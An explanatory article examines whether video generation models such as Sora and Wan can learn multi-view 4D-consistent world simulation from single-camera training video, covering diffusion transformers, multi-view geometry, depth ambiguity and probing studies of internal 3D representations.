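# Video models as world simulators: can multi-view 4D consistency emerge from single-view video training?

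## What are a video world simulator and multi-view 4D consistency?

A video generation model is a neural network that produces video from a text description, a still picture or an earlier clip. It learns from very large collections of video, most of which show each event through one camera. Some AI developers believe that, with enough data and computing power, such a model learns to simulate the three-dimensional world in front of the camera as well as the look of video. A model that does this is a video world simulator. Multi-view 4D consistency is one of the strictest tests of whether a model does so. "4D" means three dimensions of space plus time, and a model has this consistency if several cameras aimed at one generated event would all show the same scene at every moment.

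The belief became widely known through OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators*, the technical report released with the video model Sora on February 15, 2024. Sora could generate up to a minute of high-definition video, and OpenAI described several abilities that had appeared when it trained the model at scale. People and objects moved consistently through three-dimensional space as the virtual camera shifted and turned. People, animals and objects could also persist while hidden or out of frame, "often, though not always", which psychologists call object permanence. A painter's new strokes stayed on the canvas. OpenAI called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale" because its engineers had put no explicit assumptions about 3D space or objects into the network. Such abilities are usually called emergent, meaning that the model learned them although nobody built them in through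 the architecture, the loss function (the error that training reduces) or labels on the data.

OpenAI also reported that glass did not shatter properly, food did not always change when someone ate it, long clips grew incoherent, and objects appeared from nowhere. A flaw in one of Sora's launch videos, which showed two pirate ships fighting inside a cup, bears directly on 3D consistency. The newsletter article *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* pointed out that the cup's rim went out of frame as the camera moved and then rose out of the waves. OpenAI presented sample videos as evidence, but no measurement of how often the geometry stayed consistent.

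In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI's Sora team again attributed object permanence to larger training runs and predicted that further scaling would bring models closer to simulating reality. OpenAI ended the Sora product on April 26, 2026, but other groups have since made its claim measurable. For example, *Orbia* (Lu, Fang et al., 2026) tested 27 models on whether their output forms a consistent 3D world.

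### How a video model produces a clip

Sora is a diffusion transformer. William Peebles, who later co-wrote the Sora report, and Saining Xie introduced this design for still images in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022). Diffusion transformers are now a dominant family of image and video generators, according to the overview *Generative Models* (2026). OpenAI withheld Sora's implementation details, so the worked examples here use numbers from an open model that Alibaba's Wan Team documented in *Wan* (2025).

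A separate network first compresses a video clip into latents, a smaller block of numbers. Wan's compressor shrinks height and width eightfold, keeps the first frame separate, and merges every four frames after it into one. An 81-frame clip at 1280 by 720 pixels becomes 21 latent frames of 160 by 90 positions, with 16 numbers at each position.

The model then cuts the latents into patches of two by two positions, which gives 21 × 45 × 80 = 75,600 patches. Each one covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels over about four frames, hence the name spacetime patch. The transformer processes these patches as a language model processes word fragments. Attention lets each patch use information from every other patch, so a patch that shows a cup in frame 70 can use information from patches that show the cup in frame 5.

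Denoising turns this network into a generator. During training, the software blends a real clip's latents with random noise, in a proportion *s* between 0 and 1:

noisy = *s* × clean + (1 − *s*) × noise

The network receives the noisy latents, the value of *s* and a caption, and predicts the difference, clean latents minus noise. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction. OpenAI trained Sora to predict the clean patches directly, but the two targets are interchangeable because clean = noisy + (1 − *s*) × difference. To make a new clip, the model starts from pure noise, removes a little of it at each of many steps, and passes the result to a decoder that converts latents back into pixels.

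This training error has no term for depth, the camera's position, or whether the cup in one frame is the same cup as in another. The model does receive words about camera movement, because Wan's developers labeled some videos for camera angle and motion to write better captions. If the model learns 3D structure, it does so because that makes the missing pixels easier to predict. The claim of emergence relies entirely on this mechanism and is reasonable, but experiments are needed to show how far the effect goes.

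Sora processes all frames of a clip together. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) credits this "foresight of many frames at a time" with keeping a subject the same when it briefly goes out of view. But because later frames influence earlier ones, the model has to finish the entire clip before anyone can watch it. This rules out games and live simulations, where the user's next move is still unknown.

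Interactive systems such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3 therefore work autoregressively, generating one frame or a short chunk of frames at a time, each conditioned on what came before. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li et al., 2025) writes the probability of a video as the probability of frame 1, times that of frame 2 given frame 1, times that of frame 3 given frames 1 and 2, and so on. In the hybrid models it studies, a small diffusion process models each of these factors.

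Generating video in sequence has two weaknesses. The first is that models are usually trained to continue real footage, but in use they must continue their own imperfect frames, so errors compound. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by making the model continue its own output during training, and reached 17 frames per second on a single graphics processor. The second weakness is limited memory. Their system keeps a fixed number of recent frames and discards the oldest whenever a new one arrives. If an object stays out of view for longer than that window, none of the remaining frames show it.

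### One scene, many cameras

If someone uses a phone to film a person walking past a cup on a table, the result is a single-view (or monocular) video. The phone may move, but it records each instant from only one position. If three people film the same walk from three sides, with their clocks aligned, they produce a synchronized multi-view video. A camera pose is the camera's position and orientation relative to the scene.

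The world state behind a video is the set of facts about the scene at a given time that determine what can happen next, including facts out of view, such as the handle on the far side of a cup or the coffee inside it. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, usually in response to actions. For example, it might predict that the cup slides when someone pushes the table. "World simulator" is a stronger term for a model that can play out the world's behavior across many situations, and researchers dispute whether any video model qualifies.

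A set of frames has 3D consistency if one static scene accounts for all of them. With only the cup and the table, a single arrangement of objects must look like frame 1 from the first camera pose, like frame 2 from the second, and so on. Multi-view 4D consistency extends this requirement to a scene that changes. There must be a single sequence of world states, one per instant, such that every frame shows what a camera with that frame's pose would see at that frame's instant. The walking person makes this much harder, because their position and posture at noon are different one second later.

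Researchers who generate multi-view video commonly picture their task as a grid. *4Real-Video-V2* (2025) describes a method for generating such grids and uses the layout adopted here, with one viewpoint per row and one instant per column. *Dynamic-eDiTor* (2025), a method for editing moving scenes, has the same arrangement. Here is the walk past the cup, filmed by one phone that moves from the left of the table to the right:

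| Camera pose | Instant 1: person enters | Instant 2: person nears table | Instant 3: person passes cup | Instant 4: person moves on | Instant 5: person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left of table | filmed | filmed | – | – | – |
| In front of table | – | – | filmed | – | – |
| Right of table | – | – | – | filmed | filmed |

The phone has filled five of the fifteen cells, one per column. A phone on a tripod would also have filled one cell per column, all in the same row. Filling a whole column would require seeing one moment from all sides, which no single ordinary camera can do while things move. Generated video has the same limit. *UniView* (2026), a method for generating the missing views, starts from the observation that a clip along a moving camera path supplies only one new view per time step. Such a clip also mixes camera motion with scene motion. When the cup shifts relative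 to the person between instants 2 and 3, part of the shift comes from the phone's movement and part from the person's.

### Three demands of rising difficulty

The easiest kind of consistency for a generated video is between neighboring frames. A cup, for example, should remain a cup, in nearly the same place and without a sudden change of color. *WorldMark* (Xu, Lin et al., 2026), a benchmark for interactive video models, scores this by counting hard cuts and pairs of adjacent frames whose appearance differs by more than a fixed threshold. It describes consistency at this scale as near-saturated and consistent geometry over long stretches as still unsolved.

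Smoothness is a weak guarantee of consistency because small errors add up. If the cup grows by half a percent with each frame, hardly anyone would notice the difference between neighboring frames, but after 80 frames the cup is almost 50% larger, so no cup of fixed size could match every frame.

Revisit consistency further requires that a place look as it should when the camera returns to it after looking away. If the phone pans from the cup to the window and back, the cup should be where it was, with the same chip in its rim, while the person should have walked on in the meantime. A model can show an empty table or a different cup instead without any visible jump, since either could plausibly follow a shot of a window. *DreamX-World 1.0* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks such as WorldScore mostly examine short-term properties and never make the camera come back. A model can therefore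 score well on them even if it fails to preserve a scene once the camera turns away.

A return that looks right can still be inconsistent. *R2M-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of memory, distinguishes several failures: a model may keep the surface appearance but change which place it is, keep the objects but distort their arrangement, or produce two plausible views that could not belong to one persistent world. Lu and colleagues add that a successful return does not establish consistency during the rest of the journey. They also sensibly allow a model to invent what is in regions the input never showed, as long as it then keeps what it invented.

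The hardest requirement is that views from different cameras match at the same instant. At instant 3, the left and right cameras must show the same stride, with the same foot forward, and the same cup handle from opposite sides. *ChronosObserver* (2025), a method for generating synchronized views, reports that simply reusing a camera-controlled video model for several viewpoints produces views that contradict one another in 3D at the same timestamp. This happens because each run of the generator starts from its own noise and fills in hidden parts in its own way. One video may show the person leading with the left foot and another with the right, though each looks flawless alone.

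A single-view video cannot show this failure because it shows each instant from only one viewpoint. Returning the camera to the same person later does not replace a second camera. If the person's posture is different when the phone comes back, the person may have moved or the model may have rendered the person inconsistently, and the footage alone is often not enough to tell which.

The three demands do not form a strict ladder, though. Fiebelman, Averbuch-Elor and Benaim (2026), in *MV-Forcing*, describe a field split in two, with models that generate long videos from one camera and models that generate short clips from several. The multi-view models keep their cameras in agreement by letting attention run across the whole grid, and the cost rises with the square of the number of patches. Four synchronized clips of the size worked out above would contain 302,400 patches and sixteen times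 as many pairs to compare. So a model can make its cameras agree for a few seconds without anyone learning whether its world would survive a minute's absence. (Fiebelman and colleagues built their own system to join the two abilities.)

### The question

Can a model that has learned only from single-view video fill the whole grid coherently, so that every cell shows the same changing scene?

"Only" excludes synchronized multi-view footage, recorded camera poses and any training signal that rewards correct geometry. "Coherently" means that all the cameras show the same scene, even if it differs from the real one. One phone video of the cup is compatible with many different far sides, and a model may generate any of them. The answer matters in practice because, as *4Real-Video-V2* notes, high-quality 3D and 4D data are scarce, while ordinary video has supported rapid progress. If single-view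 footage is enough, the scarcity of 3D and 4D data largely stops being a problem.

Sora is an obvious model to examine, but OpenAI has not described its training data in enough detail to answer the question. The company's statement that it built in no assumptions about 3D applies to the network, not the data. The *Sora System Card* lists broad categories of data: public datasets and web crawls, material from partners such as Shutterstock, and datasets developed in-house. The *Sora 2 System Card* is no more specific about that model's sources. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was not sure in 2024 whether Sora's data included videos from YouTube or Facebook, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati doesn't know what data Sora was trained on*.

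When Sora appeared, Nvidia's Jim Fan and others speculated that OpenAI had also trained it on footage rendered with the game engine Unreal Engine 5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is much more than a text-to-video generator*. They had little evidence beyond dust behind a car that looked like dust in a video game and people who moved too uniformly. The possibility matters because a game engine can render the same instant from any number of virtual cameras. OpenAI did not comment on its data and has not disclosed how much of Sora's training video, if any, showed the same moment from more than one side.

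## How much of a moving 3D scene can single-camera video reveal?

A model can learn about 3D space from single-view video only through information in the footage or assumptions that fill in what the footage lacks. When the scene is static, footage from a moving camera contains almost all the information needed to recover its 3D structure. Once objects move, the same footage fits many different scenes, and the model can choose among them only by making assumptions about the world.

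### A static scene and a moving camera

An ideal camera records the direction of each point but not its distance. A point X meters to the right of the camera's line of sight and Z meters in front of it appears x pixels to the right of the image center, where

x = f X / Z

and f is the focal length in pixels, which sets the magnification. (The same rule gives the vertical position.) With f = 1000, a cup 0.2 m to the right and 2 m away appears 100 pixels from the center. So does a bucket 0.4 m to the right and 4 m away. One image places an object somewhere along a ray and leaves its distance open.

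Moving the camera recovers most of the missing depth information. If the phone slides 0.1 m to the right, the cup at 2 m shifts 50 pixels to the left, while a window at 5 m shifts only 20. This difference is called parallax, and anyone who knows how far the phone moved can convert it into distances.

The person filming rarely knows that, but the images constrain the camera's motion too. The two camera positions and the point they both see form a triangle, and a triangle lies in a plane. Let x₁ and x₂ be the directions from each camera to the same point, R the rotation between the cameras and T the displacement between them. Then

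x₂ · (T × R x₁) = 0

This equation is the epipolar constraint. R x₁ is the first direction expressed in the second camera's orientation. Its cross product with T is perpendicular to the triangle, and the equation requires x₂ to be perpendicular to that cross product. Each pixel in one frame can therefore match only pixels along a particular line in the other. When a phone slides sideways without turning, that line is the pixel's own row, so every static point stays at the same height in the image.

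Depth does not appear in the epipolar equation because the geometry between two views depends only on the cameras, not on the structure of the scene (Hartley and Zisserman, 2011, *Epipolar Geometry and the Fundamental Matrix*). Each matched point therefore adds an equation about the camera's motion alone. H. C. Longuet-Higgins showed in 1981 that eight matches are enough to solve for the rotation and the direction of travel with linear algebra, after which intersecting the rays gives the depths. The textbook chapter *Reconstruction from two calibrated views* explains the method, which requires a static scene, accurate matches, and points that do not all lie in one plane. The camera must also change position, because a camera that only pans on a tripod has zero translation (T = 0) and produces no parallax.

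Even under perfect conditions, single-camera video doesn't reveal a scene's overall size. *Epipolar Geometry and the Eight-Point Algorithm* (Tomasi, 2022) gives the example of a building photographed from two points three meters apart. A miniature a hundred times smaller, photographed from points three centimeters apart, yields identical images. This ambiguity doesn't affect consistency, because a single unknown factor rescales the whole scene.

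### Two scenes, one video

Now the phone is on a tripod and an object moves sideways, with f = 1000 pixels as before. The near and far objects below differ in size, distance and speed.

| | Near object | Far object |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the camera | 5 m | 10 m |
| True width | 0.5 m | 1 m |
| Sideways movement per frame | 0.1 m | 0.2 m |
| Width in the image | 100 pixels | 100 pixels |
| Shift per frame in the image | 20 pixels | 20 pixels |
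| Disparity with a second camera 1 m to the side | 200 pixels | 100 pixels |

The phone's video is the same in both cases. Disparity, the difference between an object's positions in two images taken at the same instant, equals f times the distance between the cameras divided by Z. A second synchronized camera immediately distinguishes the two scenes, because the disparity is 200 pixels in one and 100 in the other.

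Moving the single phone sideways does not replace the second camera. Suppose the phone moves 0.1 m per frame alongside the near object, which then stays at the same place in the image. An object twice as large at 10 m, also moving 0.1 m per frame, stays there too. The phone's movement only changes which far object looks the same as the near one. In general, if the camera is at C and the object at P, any position C + s (P − C) with s greater than zero lies on the same ray. A rigid object must keep the same s over time, or it would grow or shrink, so one unknown number remains for each moving rigid object. For a body that bends or stretches, s can vary over time and from point to point.

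*3D Trajectory Reconstruction of Dynamic Objects Using Planarity Constraints* (2017) describes every object path observed by a single moving camera as scale ambiguous, even though the camera's motion can be recovered from the static background. *Stereo 3D Object Trajectory Reconstruction* (2018) removes the ambiguity by using two cameras, whose separation sets a common scale for the object and the background.

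A moving object can also look like a static one. If the phone slides 0.1 m to the right while a toy car 5 m away rolls 0.05 m to the left, the car shifts 30 pixels to the left in the image. A motionless car 3.3 m away would shift by the same amount, so a method that assumes a static scene places the car at that distance, floating above the ground. *Learning to Segment Rigid Motions from Two Frames* (2021) detects such errors by comparing the depth computed from motion with the depth a trained network predicts from appearance. Where the two disagree, the object has probably moved.

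Single-camera video can be ambiguous even about whether the camera or the world is moving. *Who Moved?* (Wang, Wang and Cai, 2026) uses a clip filmed from inside a glass elevator, whose pixels fit an elevator rising past a city and a city sinking past a stationary elevator equally well.

### What can settle the ambiguity

Knowledge about the world rules out most of the incorrect scenes that would produce the same video. Known sizes are the simplest example. If the moving object looks like a person and is 340 pixels tall, it could be a 1.7 m person 5 m away, but a person 10 m away would have to be 3.4 m tall.

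Ground contact is nearly as strong a cue. With the phone held level 1.5 m above a flat floor, the base of an object standing 5 m away appears 300 pixels below the horizon, and the base of one 10 m away appears 150 pixels below. An object whose base appears 300 pixels below the horizon cannot be 10 m away, because its base would be 1.5 m underground. A shadow that meets the object's base suggests that it is touching the floor, while a gap between them suggests that it is in the air.

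Rigid parts keep a fixed shape, which limits how an object's distance from the camera can change over time. Camera shake provides another clue in handheld video, but not in video shot on a tripod. If a reconstruction puts a car at the wrong distance, its reconstructed path contains a copy of the camera's movement, and the car appears to tremble in time with the phone. Real cars don't move this way, so the smoother path is more plausible.

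All of these are assumptions, and a miniature film set can violate several of them. A network trained on millions of videos can learn them without anyone listing them, and in most everyday footage they should lead to the right scene. Wang and colleagues measured how reliable they are in fifteen models that reconstruct moving scenes from ordinary video. Some of their test clips show a vehicle interior, railing or window frame that moves with the camera, as in the elevator. Depending on the model, the labels for moving regions matched the physical situation in 16% to 78% of these clips, and the camera estimates did so in 37% to 85%. A model's two outputs were often inconsistent with each other.

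In another test, Wang and colleagues kept the camera path and background fixed and placed a textured sphere in the scene, either still or spinning. Spinning made the camera estimates worse at every sphere size. Reversing the spin reversed the direction of the camera error in all fourteen models that output a camera path, so the networks were attributing some of the sphere's rotation to the camera. A classical geometric method still located the camera well when given the static pixels and the length of each camera step, so the background contained the necessary evidence. These models reconstruct scenes rather than generate them, but the result is a warning that learned regularities in general can override geometric evidence clearly visible in the frame.

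No clue of this kind shows what lies behind an object. In *AnyView*, Van Hoorick, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the task of producing a new view of a moving scene from one video "fundamentally under-constrained", because most of the scene is hidden or unknown and the hidden parts may also be moving. A generator may invent the hidden parts, so the ambiguities described here do not by themselves prevent coherent output, but they limit what a model can learn from the training footage.

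### Learning depth from unlabeled video

Researchers showed in 2017 that a network can learn depth from single-view video without any depth measurements. Zhou, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning of Depth and Ego-Motion from Video*, trained two networks together. One looked at a single frame and predicted a depth for every pixel. The other looked at neighboring frames and predicted how the camera had moved. The software then lifted each pixel of the central frame into 3D at its predicted depth, moved it into the neighboring camera's coordinates, and projected it with the formula above:

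p′ ~ K T D(p) K⁻¹ p

Here p is a pixel in the central frame, D(p) is its predicted depth, T is the predicted camera motion (including rotation), K is the camera's internal calibration, and p′ is the matching position in the neighboring frame. The training error was the difference in color between the two positions. If the predicted depth or motion was wrong, the colors usually differed, and training adjusted both networks.

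On KITTI, a set of driving videos, Zhou and colleagues' predicted depths were off by about 21% on average, almost the same as those of a network trained on measured depths (20%). Always guessing the average depth of the training data gave an error of 40%, and a method trained on pairs of side-by-side cameras reached 15%. Zhou and colleagues had to rescale each prediction to match the true median depth, because single-camera video doesn't reveal overall scale, and they had to supply the camera's calibration.

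Moving objects caused errors, as the geometry predicts. A car driving ahead at the camera's speed does not shift in the image, so a method that assumes a static scene treats it as infinitely far away. Zhou and colleagues added a third output that marked pixels the static-scene formula could not explain, and gave those pixels less weight. This lowered the average error only from 22.1% to 20.8%, probably because most KITTI scenes contain little motion. Masking such pixels reduces their effect on the training error but does not teach the network how things move. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) traces the practice through Monodepth2, an influential successor that automatically drops pixels that do not change between frames, and *JEPADepth* (2026) still uses that rule.

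*3D Consistency Optimization for Self-Supervised Monocular Video Depth Estimation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds directly on this work, using surgical video in which the tissue itself moves. It turns a 16-frame clip into one cloud of 3D Gaussians (small translucent blobs) and penalizes the network when images drawn from the cloud differ from the real frames. It also penalizes the network when a point's depth disagrees between frames or when depth edges flicker. The depth penalty grows slowly for large disagreements so that moving tissue does not dominate training. Together, the three penalties cut the average depth error on one surgical dataset from 10% to 6%. Single-view video refined the network's geometry but was not its only source, because the network started from an existing model trained for 3D reconstruction.

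Lee, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Unified 3D Scene Understanding Through Physical World Modeling*, left the projection formula out of the training error. Their model learns to predict missing patches of video frames and of optical flow, the map of how far each pixel moves between frames. To estimate depth, the researchers give the model an image, have it predict the flow that a small downward camera movement would cause, and take the reciprocal of the flow's size, since nearer things shift more. On two indoor datasets that include people, the average depth error was 8.4% and 13.7%, compared with 15.4% and 20.5% for the better of two methods that assume static geometry. When the model instead predicted the next image and the researchers computed the flow from that, the error on a third dataset rose from 7.8% to 17.3%.

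That is closer to what a video generator does, and it suggests that a model can learn depth from prediction even where things move. But Lee and colleagues trained on several 3D datasets as well as the roughly 7,000 hours of internet video they collected. These datasets included walk-throughs of houses with known camera poses and Ego-Exo4D, which shows the same activities from first-person and third-person cameras. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the model would have learned from single-view video alone.

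### Multi-view information inside "monocular" video

A single camera that moves much faster than the scene sees nearly the same world state from many sides, so its video approximates footage from several cameras at one instant. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Monocular Dynamic View Synthesis*, measure this with the effective multi-view factor, which divides the distance the camera travels between two frames by the distance the scene's points travel, then averages the ratio over the video. A phone that moves at 0.5 m per second past a person walking at 1.5 m per second scores one third for points on that person. A simpler version measures the camera's angular speed around the subject in degrees per second.

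Gao and colleagues applied both measures to the standard tests for methods that use one video of a moving scene to render it from new viewpoints. Of the 23 multi-camera sequences that earlier researchers had used for scoring, 22 "teleported", meaning that the supposedly single-camera video alternated between frames from different cameras. The other multi-camera sequence and all 13 single-camera sequences showed scenes that hardly moved. In one dataset, the camera moved around its subject at up to about 200 degrees per second. To match that from 3 m away, someone filming would need to run at more than 10 m per second, roughly the pace of a champion sprinter.

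Gao and colleagues then retrained the methods on frames from only one of the cameras. Image quality fell by 1 to 2 decibels, or about 26% to 58% more squared error. They also recorded new scenes with a hand-held iPhone and more varied motion, and quality fell by another 4 to 5 decibels, or about 2.5 to 3 times the squared error. They scored only the parts of the scene that the training camera had seen, so missing regions do not explain the losses. The test cameras also stood farther apart in the new scenes, so motion may not account for all of the second drop.

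Good images could also hide bad geometry, as when one method rendered convincing new views but matched points on the moving object to the wrong places in other frames. All of these methods fitted a new network to each video, with little or no knowledge from other footage. The losses therefore show how little a single ordinary clip reveals about a scene, and a model trained on millions of clips can do better by using what it learned from other clips.

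### Why predicting video rewards geometry, and where the reward is weak

Learning geometry helps a video model only where it makes pixels easier to predict. When a phone moves past a table, thousands of patches change at once, and the camera's motion and the depth of each surface account for nearly all of those changes. A network that represents motion and depth can predict the shift of a cup it has never seen, whereas one that memorizes typical pixel patterns has to learn each case separately. Zhou and colleagues similarly argued that, in their own system, wrong geometry can predict some scenes well, such as blank walls, but fails once the training scenes are varied enough. Their argument is weaker for a video generator, because their network could make predictions only through depth and camera motion, while a generator can use any shortcut that lowers the error.

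The training reward for correct geometry weakens quickly as the error gets smaller. Suppose a model treats a cup 2 m away as if it were 2.1 m away. When the camera slides 5 cm, the cup should shift 25 pixels, but the model shifts it 23.8. An error of 1.2 pixels has little effect in a system like Wan, whose compressor has already merged each square of eight by eight pixels. Seen from the side, the same mistake displaces the cup by 50 pixels, more than the cup's own width. Training would penalize the mistake properly only if the clip later showed that side view, which a clip of a few seconds seldom does. Tests often leave out side views too. Van Hoorick and colleagues note that researchers commonly demonstrate new views of moving scenes by turning the camera only 10 to 30 degrees.

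Diffusion training further reduces the pressure to learn depth. When the added noise is light, the later frames are still visible, so the network can read the cup's position directly from them without inferring it from the cup's depth. It has to work out where things should be only when the noise is heavy.

*TrajVG* (2026), a method for training 3D reconstruction models partly on internet video, supports this concern. It warns that training only on agreement between tracked points in 2D images lets the geometry drift and lets a model satisfy the training rule through "shortcuts". It therefore mixes in footage with 3D labels. *PURE* (2026), which improves such models using unlabeled videos of moving scenes, is more encouraging. Its accuracy rose markedly with more unlabeled video and then leveled off, which the paper attributes to the fixed size of the model. Neither method is direct evidence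 about a plain video generator, since both start from or rely on models with explicit geometric outputs.

A model could also assign the right probability to every single-camera clip and still be wrong about what two cameras would show together. No amount of single-view footage can fix this by itself. For example, each side of a two-sided shop sign might switch between red and green at random, many times a second. Films from one end of the street show the front, and films from the other end show the back. They show that each side is red half the time, but not whether the two sides always match, because a camera carried around the sign reaches the other side after the colors have changed many times.

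Most real scenes are less ambiguous. A walker's legs are attached to one body, both are often visible from one side, and they move slowly enough for a passing camera to catch nearly the same stride from two angles. The optimistic view is that a single 3D world is the simplest explanation of all this footage, and that a network that finds this explanation will also make simultaneous views agree. The footage allows that outcome but doesn't guarantee it. Finding out whether large models have learned such an explanation requires experiments on their internal features and on the views they generate for several cameras.

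### How single-view is "single-view" data?

Some internet video contains far more multi-view information than a phone clip of someone walking. The clearest example is footage in which only the camera moves, such as an orbit around a statue or a tour of an empty house. Yamada, Ide and colleagues (2025), in *3D sans 3D Scans*, collected room tours from the web, including real-estate videos, and used an existing model to reconstruct 49,219 3D scenes from them. *Scalable Adaptation of 3D Geometric Foundation Models via Weak Supervision* (2026) also treats abundant static-scene internet video as training material for 3D models. Models can learn static geometry very well from such footage, but it does not show a moving scene from two viewpoints at the same moment.

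Other footage shows a scene from several viewpoints at the same or nearly the same moment. In a frozen-time shot, a ring of cameras fires at once and the film moves from one camera's image to the next, which fills a whole column of the grid. A live sports broadcast cuts between cameras in the middle of a play, the same kind of jump as the teleportation that Gao and colleagues found in the benchmarks. The replay then shows the play from a third angle. Rendered footage can also circle a single moment, as in a video game's replay mode. Split-screen videos and mirrors put two viewpoints into the same frame.

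How much a model gains from the multiple viewpoints in ordinary video depends on how its developers prepare the data. They usually split videos at cuts, which puts two angles of the same football play into different training clips and removes the most direct evidence that they show the same event. Frozen-time shots and mirrors survive the splitting. Developers also tend to filter for things other than viewpoint. Lee and colleagues, for instance, screened their internet videos for enough motion and used keywords to discard cartoons and game menus, but did not screen for how many viewpoints a clip contained. Without such a count, a developer who reports training on ordinary internet video has not shown that the model learned from single-view footage alone.

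## Do video models represent 3D geometry internally?

A video generator's internal features contain a good deal of information about depth, shape and camera movement in the videos it processes, at least when the scene is static. Researchers have shown this with probes, which are small predictors trained to read a property from a model's features without changing the model. Showing that a generator relies on this information when it makes a video is harder, and the few experiments that test this have produced conflicting results.

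### How a probe reads geometry

As a video passes through a diffusion transformer, each layer turns every patch into a long list of numbers, often several thousand. The simplest probe multiplies each number h by a fixed weight w and adds up the results:

depth = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + … + b

A linear probe predicts depth from a weighted sum of a video model's internal activations. Researchers fit the weights on videos with known depth, then test the probe on other videos. A weighted sum can compute little geometry, so if the probe predicts depth well, the model has probably computed most of the geometry already. A larger probe can find information that the model encodes in a more complex way, but it may also compute part of the geometry itself.

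*How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares several video generators using a larger probe. The method compresses a real video into latents, adds some noise, runs a single denoising step with an empty caption, and records the output of one chosen layer. The probe, a transformer of only four blocks, receives the features of four frames, the first and three others at least five frames apart. In each block, patches exchange information first within their own frame and then across all four.

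The probe has three outputs: the depth of every pixel, the camera pose of each frame relative to the first, and a point map, which gives the 3D position of every visible pixel in the first camera's coordinates. The point map is the most demanding because all four frames have to fit into one shared space. Training changes only the probe, reducing the errors in all three outputs. The videos come from CO3Dv2, in which a camera circles a single object, and DL3DV, which covers large, cluttered scenes. Huang and colleagues held back a tenth of the videos for testing and normalized the scale of every scene.

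A transformer probe that compares four frames could recover some geometry from almost any sensible features, so the scores need reference points. The lower reference is DINOv2, an image model that processes each frame separately, so only the probe relates the frames to one another. The upper reference is Fast3R, a model trained directly to predict 3D points from many images.

In the table below, lower is better for errors and higher is better for the pose score. The pose score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of frame pairs whose errors in rotation and direction of travel are both within a tolerance, averaged over tolerances from 0 to 30 degrees. Point errors are multiplied by ten.

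| Features | CO3Dv2 point error | CO3Dv2 depth error | CO3Dv2 pose score | DL3DV point error | DL3DV depth error | DL3DV pose score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (image model) | 0.559 | 0.209 | 0.508 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA (video encoder) | 0.439 | 0.214 | 0.619 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX (generator) | 0.485 | 0.231 | 0.569 | 1.748 | 0.608 | 0.486 |
| Aether (CogVideoX plus 3D training) | 0.501 | 0.249 | 0.571 | 1.566 | 0.574 | 0.527 |
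| Open-Sora 2.0 (generator) | 0.391 | 0.196 | 0.643 | 1.306 | 0.445 | 0.607 |
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion parameters (generator) | 0.284 | 0.151 | 0.736 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
| Fast3R (3D model) | 0.262 | 0.145 | 0.769 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |

Wan's point error is 8% higher than Fast3R's on CO3Dv2, which was part of Fast3R's training data, and 24% lower on DL3DV, which was not. Wan's error is about half of DINOv2's on the objects in CO3Dv2 and a little over a third of it on the scenes in DL3DV. DINOv2 predicts depth better than CogVideoX on both datasets but does much worse on points and poses. This makes sense because a single image gives strong clues to depth, while placing everything in one space requires comparing frames. The video models' advantage therefore seems to come from relating frames over time.

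Huang and colleagues also trained two versions of a reconstruction network on CO3Dv2 and DL3DV, one with DINO image features that could be adjusted during training and one with frozen Wan features. The Wan version cut the point error from 0.476 to 0.289 on CO3Dv2 and from 2.751 to 1.034 on DL3DV, so the geometry in Wan's features is accurate enough to be useful.

These results concern 3D consistency rather than multi-view 4D consistency, because almost nothing except the camera moves in either dataset. The labels came from another network, VGGT, which reconstructed each scene from all of its frames. Huang and colleagues consider these labels much more accurate than the ones supplied with the datasets, but a probe that repeats VGGT's mistakes is still scored as correct. Huang and colleagues also describe the generators as trained without any 3D data, but they used public models and did not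 control the training video, which could include camera orbits, frozen-time shots and rendered footage that carry multi-view information.

### Model size, layers and noise

If 3D structure emerges from scale, larger models should have more of it. Huang and colleagues found that Wan's point error was 23% lower at 14 billion parameters than at 1.3 billion, but CogVideoX's was 2% higher at 5 billion than at 2 billion. Wan's developers also added high-quality, high-resolution video when they built the larger model, so the data may explain the improvement as well as the size does. Huang and colleagues found no public set of models that differ only in the amount of training data, which is the comparison most needed to test OpenAI's claim about scale.

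Huang and colleagues tried three layers and four noise levels, and in every generator they found geometry clearest in the middle layers with light but not minimal noise. They suggest that the last layers specialize in the colors of individual frames, and that with almost no noise the denoising task becomes too easy to require much understanding. The best layer and noise level vary between models, though. *Gen4U* (King, Mahendran and colleagues, 2026) probed Google's generator Veo 3 and read depth most accurately about 80% of the way through the network at 30% noise, and camera pose about 75% of the way through at 60% noise.

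Scores at light noise measure how well a generator perceives an existing scene but not how it lays out a new one. In *AC3D*, Bahmani, Skorokhodov and colleagues (2024) studied the early, noisy phase of generation in 200 clips from their own text-to-video model. The slow, frame-wide motion typical of a moving camera reached about 84% of its final strength in the first tenth of the denoising process. Finer motion, such as a person's hand movements, was still unfinished halfway through. The generator therefore settles the camera's path at much higher noise levels than those where Huang and colleagues' probes worked best.

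### What training with 3D labels adds

Aether is CogVideoX trained further with 3D objectives, mostly on large synthetic scenes from games and simulators. The table shows that this training lowered the point error by 10% on DL3DV, but raised the point error by 3% and the depth error by 8% on CO3Dv2. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the training scenes, which resemble DL3DV's large spaces more than CO3Dv2's single objects. Extra 3D training can thus improve a model's internal geometry for scenes like those it was trained on without improving it in general.

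*VG3R* (2026) turns a video generator into a reconstruction system. It adapts the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, using labels from eleven 3D datasets, to output depth and a camera pose for every frame in one pass. To test how much the original video training contributed, the researchers also trained the same depth network from random starting weights, with the same data, labels and number of steps. This network scored 45.9 out of 100 on a measure that counts reconstructed surfaces as correct when they lie within 5 cm of the truth, compared with 75.3 for the network that started from Wan. The pretrained network scored only 49.2 when it received the frames one at a time.

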